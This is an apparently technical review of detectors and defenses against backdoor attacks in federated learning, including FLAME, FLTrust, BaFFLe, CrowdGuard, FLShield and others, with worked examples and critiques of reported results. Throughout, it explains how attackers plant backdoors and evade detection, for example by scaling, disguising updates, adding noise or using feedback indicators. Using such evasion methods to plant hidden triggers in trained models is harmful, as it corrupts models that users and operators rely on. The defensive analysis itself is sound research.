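| Measurement | Why a backdoor might affect it | Why an honest client might look the same |
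|---|---|---|
| Length | The attacker scales the update or trains for longer | The client has unusual data, so its model has more to learn |
| Direction | Training on triggered inputs pulls the update away from the main task | Training on a rare class also changes the direction |
| Signs of the parameter changes | The backdoor pushes some parameters against the majority | Clients with different classes disagree about many parameters |
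| Last layer | Wrong labels change the weights that lead to the target class | The client mostly holds examples of that class |
| Frequency content | Linking a trigger to a label concentrates the update in certain frequencies | Uneven labels or dataset sizes also shift the frequencies |
| Consistency over rounds | A manipulated update doesn't follow from the client's previous one | The global model fits the client's data poorly, so its updates are hard to predict |

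Detectors usually compare the directions of updates by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

### FLAME step by step

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, accept that no detector can catch every malicious update, because the attacker controls both the direction and the length of what it sends. Heavy training on triggered data turns an update away from the honest ones, and scaling makes it longer. An attacker who uses constrain-and-scale can avoid both signs. FLAME therefore filters by direction, clips by length, and adds noise to disrupt whatever remains:

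1. The server calculates the cosine distance between every pair of local models:

$$c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

2. It groups the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for crowded regions and leaves isolated points unassigned. A valid cluster must contain more than half of the clients.
3. It discards every model outside that cluster.
4. It finds the median length $S$ of the updates and clips any longer update to that length.
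5. It averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to $S$.

HDBSCAN doesn't need a preset number of clusters. Nguyen and colleagues consider this essential, because an attacker who knew the server would form three clusters could plant three different backdoors. The server would then have to sort four kinds of models, one honest and three malicious, into three clusters, and at least one backdoor would probably end up in a cluster with honest models.

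The median also removes the need to choose a clipping bound, and as honest updates shrink during training, the bound and the noise shrink with them.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the clients and may know every detail of the defense. They report that FLAME removes backdoors with a negligible loss of accuracy on image classification, word prediction and network intrusion detection. Filtering and clipping are meant to keep that loss small by reducing the noise needed. The server has to compare individual models, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. However, encrypted versions of FLAME exist.

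### An example with one unusual client

Suppose five clients each send an update with three parameters. The first parameter helps the model recognise common classes, the second helps it recognise a rare class, and the third carries the backdoor. The server doesn't know what each parameter does. Clients A to D are honest, though D holds mostly examples of the rare class, and client M is malicious.

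- A sends (1, 0, 0).
- B sends (1, 0.2, 0).
- C sends (1, 0.4, 0).
- D sends (0.3, 1, 0).
- M sends (1, 0.2, 0.3).

Here are the cosine similarities between the updates:

| | A | B | C | D | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| D | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.45 |
| M | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 1 |

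A cluster needs at least three clients. A, B, C and M lie close together, so the rule keeps them and removes D. M is more similar to A than C is.

Clipping hardly changes the result, because the median length is 1.04 and M's update has length 1.06. After averaging, the rare-class parameter moves by 0.20, half of the 0.40 that the four honest clients would have produced without M. The backdoor parameter moves by 0.07. The attacker can repeat this in later rounds, so stopping the backdoor depends on the noise in the last step.

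A less careful attacker who sent 2 for the third parameter would have a similarity of 0.45 to each of A, B and C, and the rule would remove that update. But D, an honest client with rare data, has a similarity of only 0.47 to B, so by this measure it looks about as suspicious as that attacker.

### Detectors that look for other traces

FoolsGold (2018) relies on nearly the opposite assumption to FLAME, that malicious clients with a shared goal send very similar updates while honest updates vary. According to Ye and colleagues, it compares the last layer of the clients' models and finds each client's distance to its nearest neighbour. Clients with very close neighbours then receive less weight in the average. This rule has little to detect when there is only one attacker, because no other malicious client is sending similar updates. In the example above, A, B and C would lose the most weight,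 and D would look the most trustworthy.

DeepSight (2022) also inspects the output layer, but uses it to estimate what a client trained on. The changes to each class's weights indicate which labels the client used, as do its model's outputs on random inputs. DeepSight groups clients with similar estimates and removes groups in which many clients seem to have trained on a narrow set of labels. It assumes that malicious datasets concentrate on the backdoor, but an honest client may also have data from only a few classes.

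FreqFed keeps FLAME's clustering step but changes its input. It first applies a discrete cosine transform to each update, which rewrites the update's list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then compares the transformed updates in pairs and groups them with HDBSCAN.

FLDetector asks whether a client's new update follows from its previous one. If $\Delta_i^{t-1}$ is the previous update, the server predicts the next as

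$$\hat{\Delta}_i^t = \Delta_i^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w^t - w^{t-1})$$

The matrix $\hat{H}^t$ estimates how a client's update changes when the global model changes. The server estimates one matrix for all clients from the global model's recent changes, uses it to predict each client's update, and compares the prediction with the update the client sends. It treats a client as suspicious if the prediction error is large over several rounds.

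Suppose a client's previous update to one parameter was 0.40, the global value has since risen by 0.2, and $\hat{H}^t$ is −0.5. The prediction is 0.30, so an actual update of 0.31 looks normal and one of 0.55 doesn't. FLDetector can't act until it has enough history, and Ye and colleagues found that the backdoor grew quickly in those first rounds. If the server selects a phone only once in thousands of rounds, FLDetector also has no recent update to base its prediction on.

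AlignIns (2025) checks the direction of each update in two ways. It measures the update's cosine similarity to the global model, and it counts how many of the update's largest parameter changes have the same sign as the majority of clients. The server excludes clients whose scores lie far from the median on either check, then clips the remaining updates. The sign check is meant to catch an attacker who alters a limited number of parameters without changing the overall direction much.

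### Disguise, feedback and many metrics

An attacker can imitate the honest value of any measurement it can calculate, though this usually weakens the backdoor. With 3DFed (2023), the attacker can find out how much disguise it needs. According to *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the malicious client adds an indicator to its model along with the backdoor, then checks the indicator in the next global model it receives to see whether the backdoor got in. The attacker can then use more disguise if the server seems to have rejected the update, or strengthen the backdoor if the server accepted it.

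The attacker can check each new global model to see whether the last attempt worked, so it doesn't need to know which detector the server runs. This feedback comes slowly, though, if the server rarely selects a malicious client.

MESAS (2023) makes malicious updates harder to disguise by checking several statistics in sequence, such as direction, distance, variance and extreme parameter values, and removing clients that stand out. An attacker then has to pass every check while training a model that still performs both the main task and the backdoor. MESAS argues that these aims conflict too much for the attacker to disguise the update and keep the backdoor effective.

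Adding more checks narrows the attacker's choices, but a malicious update could still pass them all by staying within the range of honest updates, which is wide when client data are non-IID. Extra checks can also exclude more honest clients. If six independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of honest clients, about 26% of honest clients will fail at least one.

The RING attack, which disguises malicious updates with noise that imitates privacy noise, evaded MESAS when enough malicious clients took part. Multi-Metrics, another defense that combines several distances, also performs poorly in independent tests. But it merges the distances into one score and keeps a preset number of clients, so its failures are weaker evidence against a detector that applies each check separately.

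Ye and colleagues point out that colluding clients can evade FoolsGold by adding random noise that makes their updates less alike. FLAME is harder to evade, but the well-informed attacker that Fenaux and colleagues tested still defeated it.

### When uneven data hide the backdoor

Ye and colleagues tested whether detectors fail even when the attack has no sophisticated disguise. They used the distributed backdoor attack and sampled 25 of 100 clients in each round. Malicious clients made up 30% of participants and poisoned 20% of their data. The researchers used five image datasets and one set of loan records. They counted a defense as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20% and clean accuracy dropped by no more than three percentage points compared with plain averaging.

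The researchers varied the data in several ways. Some tests gave clients different classes, others gave them different amounts of data, and others added noise to the images. Differences in the mix of classes did the most damage:

| Detector | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Most settings | ASR of 91.9% at Dirichlet 0.1 |
| FreqFed | Most settings | ASR of 93.5% at Dirichlet 0.1 |
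| FLDetector | Most settings, judged by the share of malicious clients caught | ASR of 96.3% at Dirichlet 0.1 |
| FoolsGold | Noisy images and unequal dataset sizes | ASR above 92% with uneven classes |
| Multi-Metrics | Few settings | ASR generally above 90% with non-IID data |

These failures happen because the traces in updates have more than one cause. When malicious clients hold data from different classes, their last-layer updates no longer resemble each other, so FoolsGold misses them. FLDetector uses one matrix to predict every client's update, and that matrix becomes inaccurate when honest clients' updates point in different directions. FLAME and FreqFed performed worse in some tests with unequal dataset sizes, because a malicious client with little data leaves only a faint trace.

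Backdoor attacks can be easier to stop when malicious clients poison more of their data or train on it for longer. When each client held two classes, FoolsGold failed if malicious clients poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded if they poisoned 40% or 50%. In the same setting, FLAME failed when malicious clients made one pass over their data and succeeded when they made three or more. Honest clients made three passes. An attacker can therefore do better by poisoning less data or training for fewer passes, and testing only against heavier attacks will overstate how well a detector works.

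In the extreme case, each honest client had a single class and the backdoor used edge-case images. Honest and malicious clients then behaved similarly, since each assigned one label to a distinctive group of images. Only FoolsGold worked, because the malicious clients shared similar poisoned images. FLDetector assumes that honest updates are easier to predict than malicious ones, but here it predicted the malicious updates better, because the global model learned more from the consistent malicious clients than from the scattered honest ones.

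Ye and colleagues also found that FLAME failed on CIFAR-10 when the data was more uneven than a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4 produces, or when each client had just one class. On CINIC-10, a larger and more varied image collection, the nine defenses failed in almost every setting. Larger networks also led to more failures.

Ye and colleagues conclude from this that detection before aggregation can't resist federated backdoors, which is a stronger claim than their results support. Three of the detectors in the table worked in most settings, and they recommend FLAME and FreqFed when client data are only mildly uneven. The results do show that a detector's success at one level of unevenness is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An operator may not know whether its clients' data are too uneven for a detector to work, because the server can't see the data.

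### FedSurrogate and the cost of false alarms

A detector can stop a backdoor and still damage the model by rejecting honest clients. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. Every client took part in every round. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when each malicious client used the complete trigger.

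| Defense | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients flagged | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |

FLAME flagged between 31.4% and 32.0% of honest clients on all four image datasets and under all three attacks, probably because of its minimum cluster size, which is 11 when there are 20 clients. A cluster of 11 of the 16 honest clients excludes the other five, or 31%. FLAME therefore seems to have kept little more than the minimum number of clients, regardless of the data.

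Uneven data explain only part of FLAME's loss of accuracy. When Abacha and colleagues gave the clients IID data from CIFAR-100, FLAME's average clean accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 71.1% for plain averaging. FLAME's filtering or added noise must have caused much of this loss.

FedSurrogate tries to reduce false alarms in three stages:

1. It measures how much the clients disagree about each layer and selects the five layers with the most disagreement. It clusters the clients with HDBSCAN on those layers alone, so that differences elsewhere don't hide the backdoor.
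2. It scores how well each client's model aligns with the average and tracks the score over several rounds. It uses these scores to move clients between the trusted and suspect groups.
3. It replaces the selected layers of each remaining suspect with those of the most similar trusted client. The repaired model then enters the average at 0.3 of the normal weight, while clients rescued in the second stage count for 0.7.

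The last stage keeps some of what a wrongly flagged client learned. It also lets a malicious client influence every layer that FedSurrogate didn't select, though at reduced weight.

The second stage, as published, is inconsistent. Abacha and colleagues say that honest clients have high alignment scores, but their rules remove trusted clients with unusually high scores and readmit suspected clients with low ones, so either the description or the rules must be reversed. The average used for the scores also gives more weight to clients that report larger datasets, so a malicious client could gain influence by overstating the size of its dataset.

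The main experiments may also favour detection. Malicious clients made five passes over their data while honest clients made two, and Ye and colleagues found that extra training by malicious clients made some attacks easier to detect. The false-alarm rate also depended heavily on a threshold. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced false alarms from 24.7% to 3.7%. Abacha and colleagues could choose the better value because they knew which clients were malicious, but a real operator wouldn't know this.

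The evaluation included attackers who knew the defense. One attack trained an honest reference model and kept each layer of the malicious update close in direction to the reference. Another placed the backdoor in the layers where the malicious and reference models were most alike. On CIFAR-10, their attack success rates (ASRs) were only 1.3% and 2.5%. A third attack, which poisoned only the layers that mattered most to the backdoor, had an ASR of 1.1% but raised the false alarm rate to 16.4%. None of these attackers built up a good score by behaving honestly before sending malicious updates.

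FedSurrogate also needs a large honest majority. The attack success rate stayed below 1.6% with up to 35% malicious clients, then rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

### FedDAB: making honest clients more alike

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents FedDAB, a defense that aims to reduce the differences between honest clients before the server compares them. FedDAB adds a term to each honest client's training loss. The term draws the features the local model computes for each input towards those of the global model and away from those of the client's previous model.

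The server then applies two checks similar to those in AlignIns. It calculates each update's average cosine similarity to the other updates. It also measures how often the signs of the 30% of parameters that changed most agree with the majority, taking the last three rounds into account. The server excludes a client if either score is at least one standard deviation from the median. It clips the remaining updates to their median length and averages them.

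One standard deviation is a strict limit. If honest scores followed a normal distribution, each check would exclude about a third of honest clients even without an attack, and two independent checks would exclude about half. Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of honest clients the defense rejects in practice.

On CIFAR-10, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0 and 30–50% malicious clients, FedDAB's average ASR was 3.2%. AlignIns averaged 4.4%, a much better result than in the FedSurrogate tests. Those tests used a more uneven split, with a parameter of 0.5, but also a different network and trigger, so the data may not be the only cause of the difference. AlignIns can also do well at 0.5. Abacha and colleagues found that it kept the average ASR to 0.2% on CIFAR-100 with that parameter.

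FedDAB kept the attack success rate (ASR) low on image data when the data became more uneven. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, its ASR was at most 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on CIFAR-100. It did worst on tweet sentiment, where the ASR was 40–45%.

Tests with parts of the defense removed suggest that the two server checks provide most of the protection. On CIFAR-100 with 30% malicious clients, the direction check alone gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 15.2%. Adding the sign check on the half of the parameters that changed most reduced it to 1.2%, and the new training loss reduced it further to 0.8%. Using information from past rounds gave mixed results. Against Neurotoxin, the average ASR across three datasets was 2.7% with no past rounds, 6.8% with two and 2.7% with three.

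The attacks were also less demanding tests than their names suggest. Neurotoxin normally avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that keeps changes to the 75% of parameters with the largest values in the global model, which is a different attack. Their projected attack gives the malicious update the same length as the entire global model. An update that long would usually be conspicuous, and FedDAB's clipping step would shorten it.

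No attacker in the study knew about FedDAB. An attacker who did could add the same loss term to its own training and imitate the features that make honest clients look alike. The robustness proof also requires fewer than a third of clients to be malicious, but most of the experiments exceeded that limit, some reaching 70%. The proof doesn't cover those results, though they may be useful evidence about the particular attacks tested.

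### FAROS: adjusting the detector every round

FAROS, from Hu and colleagues, modifies an earlier detector, Scope, which exaggerates differences between updates before comparing them. It first normalises each update, then raises the size of every parameter change to a power $\varphi$ while keeping its sign. With $\varphi = 2$, changes of 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger is nine times the smaller instead of three. If a few large changes carry the backdoor, they stand out more.

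Scope uses the same power in every round. FAROS chooses it from the variance $D_t$ of the clients' cosine distances to their average:

$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max} - 1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t}$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how quickly the power falls as the updates become more spread out. FAROS amplifies similar updates strongly, since a hidden attack may differ from them only slightly, and amplifies more varied updates less to avoid exaggerating honest differences. It then averages a core group of the most similar clients and keeps a fixed number of updates closest to that average.

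An attacker with several clients might exploit the adjustment by sending one extreme update to increase the spread and weaken the amplification for the rest. Hu and colleagues don't test this. They designed FAROS for attackers who change tactics, but tested it against three established attacks: model replacement, constrain-and-scale, and the projected edge-case attack.

On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 200 clients sampled in each round and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.4, the paper's results table lists attack success rates against these attacks of 0.5%, 3.4% and 2.7% for FAROS and 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.1% for Scope, with similar clean accuracy. However, the paper's text and tables disagree on several figures. For the edge-case attack on EMNIST digits, the table gives 3.8% for FAROS and 16.1% for Scope, while the text gives 5.8% and 6.1%, so the improvement could be 12.3 percentage points or 0.3.

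Each new component also did worse than Scope against the edge-case attack when used alone. The combination did better, with an ASR of 4.4% in the table or 5.4% in the text, compared with 6.0% for Scope. Hu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. FAROS keeps a fixed number of clients, so it may reject honest ones even when nobody is attacking.

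## Testing models with trusted data and client feedback

Clustering and anomaly scores compare clients' updates only with each other, so they generally need an honest majority and often reject honest clients with unusual data. A reference from outside the round can reduce both problems. The server can train on its own clean data and check whether each client's update points in a similar direction to its own, or run the models on test inputs and examine their outputs. It can also ask clients to test the models, since their combined data is much more varied than the server's.

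### FLTrust: comparing updates with the server's own

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset called the root dataset. Each round then works as follows:

1. The server trains the global model on the root dataset, as a client would, to get its own update $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each client's update a trust score, which is its cosine similarity to $\Delta_0$ with negative values set to zero:

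$$s_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, which lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, and adds the result to the global model:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_i s_i\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\, \Delta_i$$

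The server's own update doesn't enter the average.

Take the five clients from the FLAME example. The first parameter helps with common classes, the second with a rare class, and the third carries the backdoor. Suppose the root dataset covers both kinds of class and gives $\Delta_0 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which has length 1.

| Client | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | (1, 0, 0) |
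| B | (1, 0.2, 0) | 0.90 | (0.98, 0.20, 0) |
| C | (1, 0.4, 0) | 0.97 | (0.93, 0.37, 0) |
| D, honest with rare data | (0.3, 1, 0) | 0.80 | (0.29, 0.96, 0) |
| M, malicious | (1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.87 | (0.94, 0.19, 0.28) |

The weighted average is (0.84, 0.34, 0.06). FLAME's clustering removed D, but FLTrust gives D about as much weight as A, so the rare-class parameter moves by 0.34 instead of 0.20. But M scores higher than both A and D, because a small shift in the backdoor parameter barely changes the update's direction. An attacker who sent (0.8, 0.6, 1) would score only 0.71 but move the backdoor parameter by 0.12, about the most one client can achieve here.

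Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust with 100 root examples and, in most experiments, 20% malicious clients. The attackers used model replacement, scaling their updates by the number of clients. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust reduced the ASR from 100% to 2%. The model misclassified 18% of ordinary images, compared with 16% under plain averaging without an attack. On MNIST, the ASR stayed close to zero even with 95% malicious clients, because the server provided the reference rather than a majority of clients.

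This attack is an easy test for FLTrust, since rescaling removes everything the attacker gains from a longer update. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against FLTrust, but it aimed to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor. Two later studies used FLTrust as a baseline for their own defenses and found it much weaker: *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) and *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The results below are for CIFAR-10.

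| Study | Attack | ASR without defense | ASR with FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Scaled updates | 100% | 2% |
| Kabir and colleagues | Distributed backdoor attack | 66% | 20% |
| Gai and colleagues | Distributed backdoor attack | 92% | 47% |
| Gai and colleagues | Fixed patch | 96% | 85% |

The studies used different networks, data splits and shares of malicious clients, and the later researchers may have tuned FLTrust less carefully than their own methods. Even so, the results suggest that a malicious update can point in roughly the same direction as the server's own update and still carry a backdoor.

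Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model can end up from the best possible one under attack, for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and a root dataset drawn from the same distribution as the clients' data. The bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $|D_0|$ the number of root examples. That factor is 100 for a million parameters and 100 examples, so the guarantee is of little use for a large network.

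### Can the server hold representative data?

FLTrust needs much less clean data than the server would need to train the model without federated learning. In one MNIST experiment, a model trained only on the 100 root examples misclassified 21% of test images, while FLTrust's model misclassified 5%. A company can pay people to label 100 images, and Cao and colleagues note that Google has asked employees to type on its mobile keyboard to produce clean text.

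The trusted data must also resemble the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing a growing share of the root dataset from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the error rate without an attack stayed at 18% when that class made up 40% of the root data, then rose to 21% at 60%. At 80%, it reached 90%, the same as random guessing.

A root dataset that omits a rare class also reduces the influence of clients that hold that class. In the example above, a server with data from only the common classes might compute $\Delta_0 = (1, 0, 0)$. D's score would fall from 0.80 to 0.29, while M's would rise from 0.87 to 0.94. The rare-class parameter would move by 0.24 instead of 0.34.

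The operator can't easily check for such gaps because the clients' data are private. Kabir and colleagues consider a clean server dataset impractical for many privacy-sensitive applications. How hard it is to collect a suitable one depends on the task. Anyone can photograph road signs, but a company's employees may not type like the people who use its keyboard app, and hospitals often collaborate because each has few examples of a rare disease. The operator must also keep poisoned examples out of the root dataset, since FLTrust treats it as the standard for honest behaviour.

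### BackdoorIndicator: planting a harmless task

BackdoorIndicator uses images unrelated to the model's task, known as out-of-distribution data, so the server doesn't need representative examples. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a rival detector, explains the effect behind it. If a model already has one backdoor, planting another with the same target label can preserve the first. The server uses this effect as follows:

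1. It trains the global model to assign chosen labels to a set of unrelated images. It might, for example, teach a CIFAR-10 model to label some images of handwriting "bird".
2. It sends this model to the clients, who train it on their own data.
3. It runs each returned model on the unrelated images and measures, for each class, how many still get the planted label.
4. If the result for any class exceeds a threshold, the server treats the client as malicious and that class as the attacker's target.

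Ordinary training should weaken the planted task, while training a backdoor that targets "bird" should help preserve the task's "bird" labels. This lets the server look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

The server can wrongly flag honest clients because neural networks often assign unrelated images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. If the threshold is 60% and an honest client's model labels 70% of the handwriting "bird" because of this bias, the server would flag that client. *Coward* argues that training the model on random unrelated images makes the bias worse. A client whose photographs are mostly of birds might be at particular risk, although that also depends on which images the server chooses.

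### CLIP-Fed: using a pretrained model as a reference

Gai and colleagues propose CLIP-Fed, in which the server generates its own reference data. The defense uses CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text in the same feature space. CLIP can classify an image by finding the closest text description, without task-specific training.

1. The server uses a multimodal language model to create labelled images from prompts such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves".
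2. It adds noise to the image frequencies that a visible patch changes most. The altered images imitate triggered ones but keep their correct labels.
3. In each round, it filters the clients' models by clustering, much as FLAME does, and averages the rest.
4. It retrains the averaged model on the generated images. One loss moves the model's features towards CLIP's features for the correct class and away from those for other classes.
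5. A second loss, $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{CLIP}} \,\Vert\, p_w)$, rewards correct labels and also penalises differences between the model's predictions $p_w$ and CLIP's.

On CIFAR-10 with a fixed patch, CLIP-Fed reduced the ASR from 96.1% to 2.8%, and FLAME reduced it to 3.6%. However, FLAME lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 70.8%, while CLIP-Fed raised it to 81.5%. The difference in ASR was larger on a version of CIFAR-10 with several rare classes. With 40% malicious clients, the ASR on that version was 4.9% for CLIP-Fed and 10.6% for FLAME.

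The experiments don't show how much of the protection comes from CLIP. In the fixed-patch test on CIFAR-10, removing either the feature correction or the prediction matching raised the attack success rate to between 6% and 8%, but Gai and colleagues never tested the defense without the clustering step. They varied the trigger's size and the share of poisoned data, but didn't test an attacker who trained the backdoor to survive CLIP's corrections.

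CIFAR-10 suits this defense unusually well because CLIP already recognises everyday objects. CLIP's guidance could be much less reliable for specialised medical scans, and its image features have no obvious use in next-word prediction. The server also has to trust that CLIP has no backdoor.

### BaFFLe: voting on the new global model

Clients already hold the varied data that is hard for a server to collect. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) has some of them test each new global model. The server doesn't need to inspect individual updates, so BaFFLe works with secure aggregation.

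1. The server randomly selects ten validators and sends them the new model and the last 21 models that it accepted.
2. For each pair of consecutive models, a validator measures two changes for every class. One is the change in the share of its data that belongs to the class but gets a wrong label. The other is the change in the share that wrongly gets that class's label. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per pair.
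3. The validator compares the newest set of changes with earlier ones, using a measure of how isolated each set is from its neighbours. It votes to reject the new model if the result is above the average for recent models.
4. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

A backdoor that makes a model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds may also make it misclassify other cars. The validators look for such side effects.

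Andreina and colleagues tested model replacement by a single malicious client on an already accurate model. With a threshold of $q = 5$ votes and only clients voting, BaFFLe caught every attack on CIFAR-10 and rejected at most 2.9% of clean models. When the server validated alone, it rejected 11–19% of clean models. Thresholds of five to seven votes gave the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

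BaFFLe made no errors on FEMNIST with the same settings, but the attack in that test relabelled an entire class of characters. Any validator with examples from the class could see the damage, so the result is weak evidence that BaFFLe can detect hidden triggers. When the comparison window was cut from 20 past models to 10, BaFFLe missed every FEMNIST attack.

Andreina and colleagues also tested an attacker who adjusted the malicious model until it looked normal on the attacker's own clean data. On CIFAR-10, client voting missed 11% of these attacks in one of three data splits and none in the other two. The attacker couldn't tune the model to the validators' private data. But in *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found that BaFFLe failed against constrain-and-scale, with an attack success rate of 80%. Their model was less fully trained, so its normal changes between rounds were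 probably larger and easier to hide an attack in.

Each validator has to download about 200 MB of earlier models, at 10 MB per model. Andreina and colleagues estimate that compression could cut this to 20 MB. To save a round of communication, they have the next round's training clients act as validators.

### CrowdGuard: looking inside each client's model

BaFFLe tests a model after averaging has mixed the malicious update with honest ones. CrowdGuard tests every client's model before aggregation and examines its hidden layers as well as its predictions. Rieger and colleagues reason that an attacker can keep the model's answers correct on clean inputs but must still change how some neurons behave.

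A client's model can leak information about its training data, so validators must not be able to copy the models they test. CrowdGuard runs the tests inside protected hardware that hides the models from the computer's owner.

1. Each validator runs its own data through the global model and every client's model, recording the output of every layer.
2. It measures how far each client's outputs are from the global model's, using both cosine and Euclidean distance. It then divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own model.
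3. It subtracts 1 from each ratio and squares the result, keeping the sign. A ratio of 1.5 becomes 0.25, while a ratio of 3 becomes 4, so large differences stand out.
4. It averages these values within each class and reduces them to one number per model for each kind of distance. Statistical tests then check whether the numbers are spread evenly around the median and whether there are outliers.
5. If a test finds a significant difference, the validator splits the models into two clusters and marks the smaller one as malicious. It repeats the tests on the rest until it finds nothing more.
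6. The server sorts the validators' lists of votes into two clusters and discards the smaller. It then adopts the most common list in the larger cluster.

The last step is meant to tolerate mistakes better than a simple majority vote. If 49 of 100 validators lie to protect a malicious model, one mistake among the 51 honest validators would leave only 50 votes against it, which isn't a majority.

CrowdGuard correctly classified every client in almost all the tests, including one with 49 malicious clients out of 100. The exception was the first round of training from random parameters, when it couldn't tell malicious clients from benign ones, although the model didn't learn a backdoor.

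These perfect scores come from a limited set of attacks. The attackers tried to imitate honest models, but each still trained its local model to an attack success rate of 100%. Rieger and colleagues report that stronger disguise made the backdoor too weak to survive averaging. Their main comparison covers a single round, so it doesn't show whether weaker malicious updates could build up a backdoor over many rounds.

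Checking 20 models took each validator an average of 29.5 seconds in protected hardware, compared with 12.8 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. Communication is a larger obstacle to wider use. If every client tests every other client's model, 20 clients require 380 model transfers per round and 100 clients require 9,900. Rieger and colleagues designed CrowdGuard mainly for collaborations between institutions, which are more likely to have the necessary hardware and bandwidth.

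### FLShield: testing blended models

FLShield protects the models without special hardware on the clients by blending several updates before anyone tests them. Kabir and colleagues offer two ways to do this. For small systems, the server builds one candidate model around each client's update:

$$E_i = w^t + (1 - \tau)\,\Delta_i + \tau\,\bar{\Delta}_i$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_i$ is an average of the other updates, weighted towards those pointing in a similar direction and excluding those pointing the opposite way. The constant $\tau$ sets how much the other updates contribute. For large systems, the server instead clusters the updates and averages each cluster to make one candidate. In tests with a standard reconstruction attack, Kabir and colleagues couldn't recover recognisable training images from the blended models.

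Randomly chosen clients report how much each candidate model reduces the loss on each class, compared with the previous global model. For example, if a candidate lowers the loss on birds from 0.50 to 0.45 but raises the loss on cars from 0.40 to 0.70, its scores are 0.05 for birds and −0.30 for cars. The server discards outlying reports, averages the rest, and ranks each candidate by its lowest class score, which is −0.30 in this example. It keeps the top half of the candidates, then clips and averages the client updates that produced them.

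On CIFAR-10, with 40% malicious clients using the distributed backdoor attack, both versions reduced the ASR from 66.3% to 1.7%. Perfectly identifying and removing all malicious updates gave an ASR of 2.8%. Clean accuracy was 79.8% with clusters and 77.9% with one candidate per client, compared with 78.9% without a defense.

Keeping exactly half of the candidates excludes some honest clients even when the ranking is perfect. With one candidate per client and 40% malicious clients, the server drops one in six honest clients. If nobody is attacking, it drops half of all clients. Losing their data did little harm to accuracy in these experiments, but it could matter more when few clients have examples of a rare class.

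### Why client votes can fail

None of these validators has the trigger, so they can detect only a backdoor's effects on clean data. If those effects are no larger than the normal variation between honest models, the tests cannot detect the backdoor. Andreina and colleagues designed their error comparison for semantic backdoors and suggest that other kinds may need different tests. A validator might happen to have an image that contains a semantic trigger, such as a photograph of a purple car. But BaFFLe needs at least five validators to object, and CrowdGuard discards minority votes. These rules limit the influence of dishonest clients, but they would also overrule a single honest client whose data revealed the backdoor.

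Malicious validators can vote to reject clean models or to accept backdoored ones. With ten validators and $q = 5$, where five votes to reject block a model, five malicious validators can block every clean model. If three malicious validators always vote to accept, a backdoored model passes unless at least five of the seven honest validators vote to reject it. Andreina and colleagues estimate that BaFFLe tolerates about three malicious validators out of ten if half of the honest ones misjudge the model.

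Random selection can choose more malicious validators than that limit allows. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, a random group of ten validators includes at least five of them in about 2.5% of rounds. With 30 malicious clients, this happens in about 14% of rounds. Protected hardware doesn't solve the problem, because a malicious client can still give false data to CrowdGuard's genuine testing code. FLShield's outlier filter stopped most false reports in the FLShield paper's tests. But when malicious validators changed their true results as little as possible, the cluster version's rates of detecting malicious updates and keeping honest ones both fell by 10%.

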